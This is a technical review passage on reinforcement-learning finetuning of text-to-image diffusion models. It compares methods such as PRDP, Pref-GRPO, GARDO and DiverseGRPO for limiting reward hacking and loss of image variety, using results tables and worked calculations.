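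The largest gains on complex prompts have come from training on complex prompts. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) used GenEval2's templates to make 20,000 training prompts and combined several rewards. In its experiments, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 12.4 to 39.9 out of 100, a far larger improvement than training on the original GenEval had brought. Because the test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, the result shows that the model can learn to handle complex requests of this kind, but not that it would handle other kinds.

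## When does a higher reward stop meaning a better image?

A reward model learns from a limited set of images, and finetuning can lead the generator to produce images very unlike them. The score may then keep rising while the images get worse, a problem called reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a training reward as hackable if some model that maximises it makes images of lower true quality than the original model did. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so researchers inspect the images, ask people to compare them, or use scores not used in training.

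Finetuning can also make all the images for one prompt look alike. The two problems often appear together, but images can become alike even when the reward is accurate.

### Errors in the reward and their effects

| Training reward | Error or omission | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | Ignores the prompt | Nearly the same picture for every prompt |
| ImageReward, through its gradient | Favours fine texture | Too much detail and high-frequency noise |
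| HPSv2 | Favours strong colour | Severe oversaturation |
| UnifiedReward | Favours dark pictures | One unnaturally dark style |
| Text accuracy | Checks only the letters | Noise and blurred backgrounds |
| GenEval | Checks only objects, numbers, colours and positions | Noise and blurred backgrounds |

How the aesthetic predictor, the text reader and the detector work explains what they fail to measure. For the other three rewards, the error is inferred from the images. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both colour changes in finetuning FLUX. The images darkened gradually with UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images. With HPSv2, they suddenly became badly oversaturated at around step 160, while the score kept rising.

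### PRDP and the aesthetic score

Deng and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents the first failure in the table. They finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the aesthetic score for 250 rounds of 512 images, using 45 animal names as prompts. They then used HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not part of the reward, to check how well the images matched their prompts.

DDPO, which has no KL penalty, generated near-identical images regardless of the prompt. PRDP with a small KL weight, $\beta=0.1$, did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. As the weight increased, HPSv2 and PickScore recovered. With $\beta=10$, the images matched their prompts as well as the original model's did, and their aesthetic score was still much higher.

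The published code averages the log-ratios over 50 steps instead of adding them, so its weight of $\beta = 10$ is effectively 0.2. In the formula for the optimal model, an effective weight of 0.2 makes an image that scores one point higher about 150 times more likely, relative to the original model. Without the averaging, a weight of 10 would make it only 1.1 times more likely, which is probably too little to allow much improvement. Anyone who copies the value of $\beta$ but not the averaging would therefore get a very different penalty.

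The test shows that PRDP needs a substantial penalty to resist hacking, since the regression alone did not help. It is therefore little evidence that the runs on 100,000 prompts, where $\beta$ was $3\times10^{-6}$, resisted hacking. Scoring the model trained on HPSv2 with PickScore, and the model trained on PickScore with HPSv2, would have been an easy check on those runs.

### Does a long prompt list protect against hacking?

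Training on more prompts may help keep the reward tied to image quality. A model that trains on 45 prompts can learn one high-scoring picture for each. With 100,000 prompts, it rarely sees the same one twice, so it mostly learns changes that raise the score on many prompts at once. But stronger contrast and extra texture also raise the score on many prompts, without necessarily making the images better.

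Most of the evidence suggests that a large prompt set is not enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX with DanceGRPO on the HPDv2 training prompts. Its GenEval score dropped to 0.54, compared with the 0.66 that Xue and colleagues had measured for the original model. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking and also describe over-stylised images with exaggerated contrast. In the Pinterest study, ReFL produced noisy textures despite a pool of 1.5 million prompts.

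The best counterexample is the Pinterest team's policy-gradient model, whose images human raters clearly preferred to the original model's. But that run also trained on real images, and without them the pictures were grainier. There seems to be no published experiment that compares the amount of reward hacking with a short and a long prompt list when both runs train on the same number of images.

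### Small score differences and pairwise comparisons

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to the illusory advantages that GRPO creates when it divides nearly equal scores by their small standard deviation.

Suppose a score is the sum of an image's quality and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.003. The error makes up 8% of the variance in the advantages if quality has a standard deviation of 0.01 within the group, but 90% if that standard deviation is only 0.001. Dividing by the group's standard deviation of scores makes the advantages equally large in both cases, whereas without the division they would be about 30% as large in the second case as in the first.

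The division is harmful mainly when the reward model has a consistent bias, such as a preference for saturated colour, because random errors would largely cancel over many prompts. As images become more alike during training, the bias can determine more and more of the comparisons.

#### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO shows a judge every pair of images in a group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward:

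$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb 1\,[\,x_i \text{ preferred to } x_j\,].$$

Wang and colleagues finetuned FLUX on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images, using UnifiedReward-Think to compare pairs of images directly. They tested the result on GenEval and on their own UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts covering skills such as logical reasoning and text rendering and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

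| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP score | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward, as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pairwise judge, as win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

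The fourth and fifth rows use the same scorer, so the difference between them shows the effect of win rates. Wang and colleagues report that switching to win rates greatly reduced the dark style, and they call relative comparison the key stabilising factor. But the switch accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench, while the rest came with the new judge.

Win rates also do not solve the problem of tiny differences. If the judge's choices are consistent, eight images always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however much or little they differ. They do limit the influence of a single extreme score. In a group of eight, an outlier can have an advantage of 2.65 with ordinary scores, but the best image can reach only 1.53 with win rates. This may be why win rates helped, since an image that exploits the scorer is likely to be an outlier. The larger benefit probably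 comes from a judge that compares similar images more accurately than two separate scores can.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, but the added scoring time is manageable. In a timing test, scoring took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16.

#### Giving small differences less weight

Sun and colleagues keep ordinary scores but drop the division within each group. They replace an image's difference from the group mean, $\Delta r$, with

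$$\operatorname{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma},$$

and then scale by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With $\gamma=1$, for example, a difference one-tenth as large gets one-hundredth of the weight. On FLUX, this version reached 0.67 on GenEval, while DanceGRPO dropped to 0.54. The method assumes that large differences are more trustworthy, which fails when an image gets a very high score by exploiting the reward.

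### Penalising only suspicious images

A KL penalty on every image limits reward hacking but slows learning. GARDO (He et al.) therefore applies the penalty only to images whose training reward looks too high compared with their scores from other models. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average of the same share on two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. For example, when the training reward is text accuracy, an image that scores higher than 95% of the batch on that reward but only 35% on average on the other two gets a value of 0.60. The penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest values.

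GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one when the two drift too far apart or after a set number of steps. A third component gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. These results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. Variety is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, measured with the image-recognition model DINOv3.

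| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without KL | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| The same, without division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| GRPO with KL, without the division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

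GARDO kept the full gain on GenEval and avoided most of the loss on HPSv3. Its HPSv3 score was still slightly below the original model's, so it reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Removing the division by the standard deviation recovered only about 6% of the HPSv3 loss, but this isn't a fair test of the argument about tiny reward differences, because the detector's rewards are usually either equal or clearly different.

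The comparison between GARDO and an ordinary KL penalty is at equal training time. With longer training, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty also reached 0.95 on GenEval with little loss of image quality, so GARDO's main advantage is speed. Resetting the reference model also removes any fixed limit on total drift. When He and colleagues extended a text-rendering run from 600 to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

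A weaker penalty also helped the model draw more objects than its training prompts had asked for. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, the model finetuned with GARDO drew exactly ten objects in 38% of cases, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty, 9% for GRPO with a strong penalty, and 1% for the original model.

### Training on several rewards

With two rewards, an exploit increases the combined score only if it raises one by more than it lowers the other. In the FLUX experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding the CLIP score to HPSv2 brought the UniGenBench score back up from 58.77 to 61.81, slightly above that of the original model. The images were still oversaturated, but less so. Since HPSv2 is a finetuned CLIP, the two scorers probably share some errors, which no weighting of the two can correct.

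Extra rewards can also slow progress on the main one. When He and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, text accuracy improved much more slowly than with their own method, GARDO. GARDO uses the same two extra scorers only to decide which images to penalise, so the model isn't trained to maximise them.

### Why images of one prompt become alike

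A user who generates four pictures usually wants to choose among different ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain why reward training works against this. Suppose a prompt's images fall into several kinds, such as portraits from the front and from the side. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, then under idealised training its share changes at the rate

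$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big).$$

For two kinds of image, the ratio of their shares grows as $\exp((\bar r_1-\bar r_2)\,t)$. Starting from equal shares, the kind with the higher mean reward makes up 95% of the images when the exponent reaches 3. A smaller difference in reward only delays this. This can happen even if the reward has no error, since people may slightly prefer the frontal portraits.

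A strong enough KL penalty keeps one kind of image from taking over. At the optimum, the ratio of the two shares is the original ratio multiplied by $\exp((\bar r_1-\bar r_2)/\beta)$. If the rewards differ by 0.01, equal shares become 73% and 27% with $\beta=0.01$, but with $\beta=0.001$ the weaker kind practically disappears. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) proves that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal model produces only the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. It adds that training estimates the penalty from the model's own samples. Once the model stops generating a kind of image, the penalty therefore can't bring it back.

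*Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) gives an early example of the effect in a face generator. DDPO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered around the original model's highest-scoring sample.

#### How to measure variety

The usual way to measure diversity is to generate several images of each prompt from different starting noise and average the distances between all pairs. The distances are computed with a network such as DINOv3, or with DreamSim, which was trained to match human judgements of similarity. Some papers also report FID between the finetuned model's set of images and the original model's, but this is harder to interpret because FID also changes when the images improve.

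Pairwise distance is also a flawed measure of variety because wrong images increase it, so a model that stops making mistakes looks less varied. Zhang and Liu dealt with this by comparing only correct images.

#### Rewarding unusual images

*DiverseGRPO* sorts each group into clusters of similar images and gives every image a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the size of the group and $n_k$ the size of the image's cluster. In a group of 24 with clusters of 20 and 4, the square roots are 1.10 and 2.45. With the published weight of 0.7, the two bonuses differ by 0.95, which is more than the average PickScore of 0.88 in the same experiments. Unless the code rescales the bonus, it would outweigh almost any difference in quality within such a group.

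The first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variety, but the usual KL penalty is weakest there because it divides by the noise variance. *DiverseGRPO* also replaces this penalty with the unweighted squared distance from the original model, applied only over the first four steps.

| Generator and training reward | DreamSim distance: Flow-GRPO | DreamSim distance: DiverseGRPO |
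|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 |

These are gains of 14% to 19%, and PickScore and ImageReward also rose slightly. But the Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so a comparison with a baseline that has an ordinary one would better show what the new method adds.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, which makes three changes. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a compact subset, so that outliers don't dominate the update. It adds noise to the prompt embedding, mostly in the early steps. It also adds a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group.

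This bonus can change which images earn the highest total, because the bonuses for the individual steps add up to a term that depends on the finished image, although the paper presents it as leaving the optimal model unchanged. The change is arguably desirable, since a bonus that left the optimum unchanged would also leave the loss of variety in place. At the same level of alignment, DRIFT's images were between 3.9% and 81.4% more varied than those of other methods. With a range this wide, the benefit evidently depends a lot on the reward and the baseline.

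GARDO's variety component multiplies an image's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, but only if the advantage is positive. A low-scoring image therefore gains nothing from being unusual, which makes this safer than adding a bonus to every image. In the GARDO table, the component raised variety from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's level.

### Are black-box methods harder to hack?

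Policy-gradient finetuning is plausibly slower to exploit a reward's errors than finetuning that uses the reward's own gradient. The reward's gradient shows how to change every pixel to raise the score fastest, and those changes can include textures that nobody wants. A policy gradient can only reinforce images that the model already generates.

The evidence favoring black-box training over reward gradients comes mainly from the Pinterest study, where raters ranked the policy-gradient model above ReFL and DRaFT, but those runs also differed in final reward or training set-up. Black-box training also has failures of its own, including the oversaturation, the dark style and the near-identical animals. The two approaches may differ mostly in how quickly they fail. AlignProp made the same picture for every prompt within two epochs when it always used the full gradient, while the DDPO run that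 ended the same way lasted 250 rounds.

Reward hacking is still easier to stop in time when it happens more slowly. But showing that a slower-hacking method is also safer at the same reward would require training both kinds of method with the same penalty and data, stopping them at the same score, and having people compare the images. The DanceGRPO and ReFL runs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 would be a good starting point because they ended with nearly equal HPSv2.1 scores.

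### Checks beyond the training reward

A held-out score helps only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2. PickScore and ImageReward rose, but UniGenBench and GenEval fell, so anyone checking only the preference models would have concluded that the training worked. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Trust*, also trained FLUX with GRPO on HPSv2, but PickScore fell from 0.2270 to 0.2242 and ImageReward from 1.148 to 1.061. Related scorers therefore reveal the problem only in some runs. A model trained on a preference score also needs a test of whether it follows the prompt, and a model trained on a detector needs a test of how its images look.

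When methods are compared after the same number of training steps, a slow method can look safe only because it has not yet raised the reward much. Plotting held-out scores and variety against the training reward is more informative. *DiverseGRPO* and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* do this for variety.

Human comparisons remain necessary because automatic scorers can make the same errors. Raters should compare images from both models for the same prompts without knowing which model made each one, and the original model should run with its usual guidance. Wang and colleagues used five annotators to check UniGenBench's judge, whose verdicts matched the majority's in 83% of 400 cases. That supports the benchmark's scores but does not show that people prefer the finetuned model's images.

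No one seems to have counted how often papers run these checks. The main experiments in *Pref-GRPO*, *GARDO* and *DiverseGRPO* all include held-out scores, and the last two also measure variety, but none includes a human comparison of the finetuned models' images. PRDP's large runs include none of the three checks. Other studies, including the Pinterest, DPOK and DDRL ones, do collect human votes, but few papers measure variety unless they set out to improve it.
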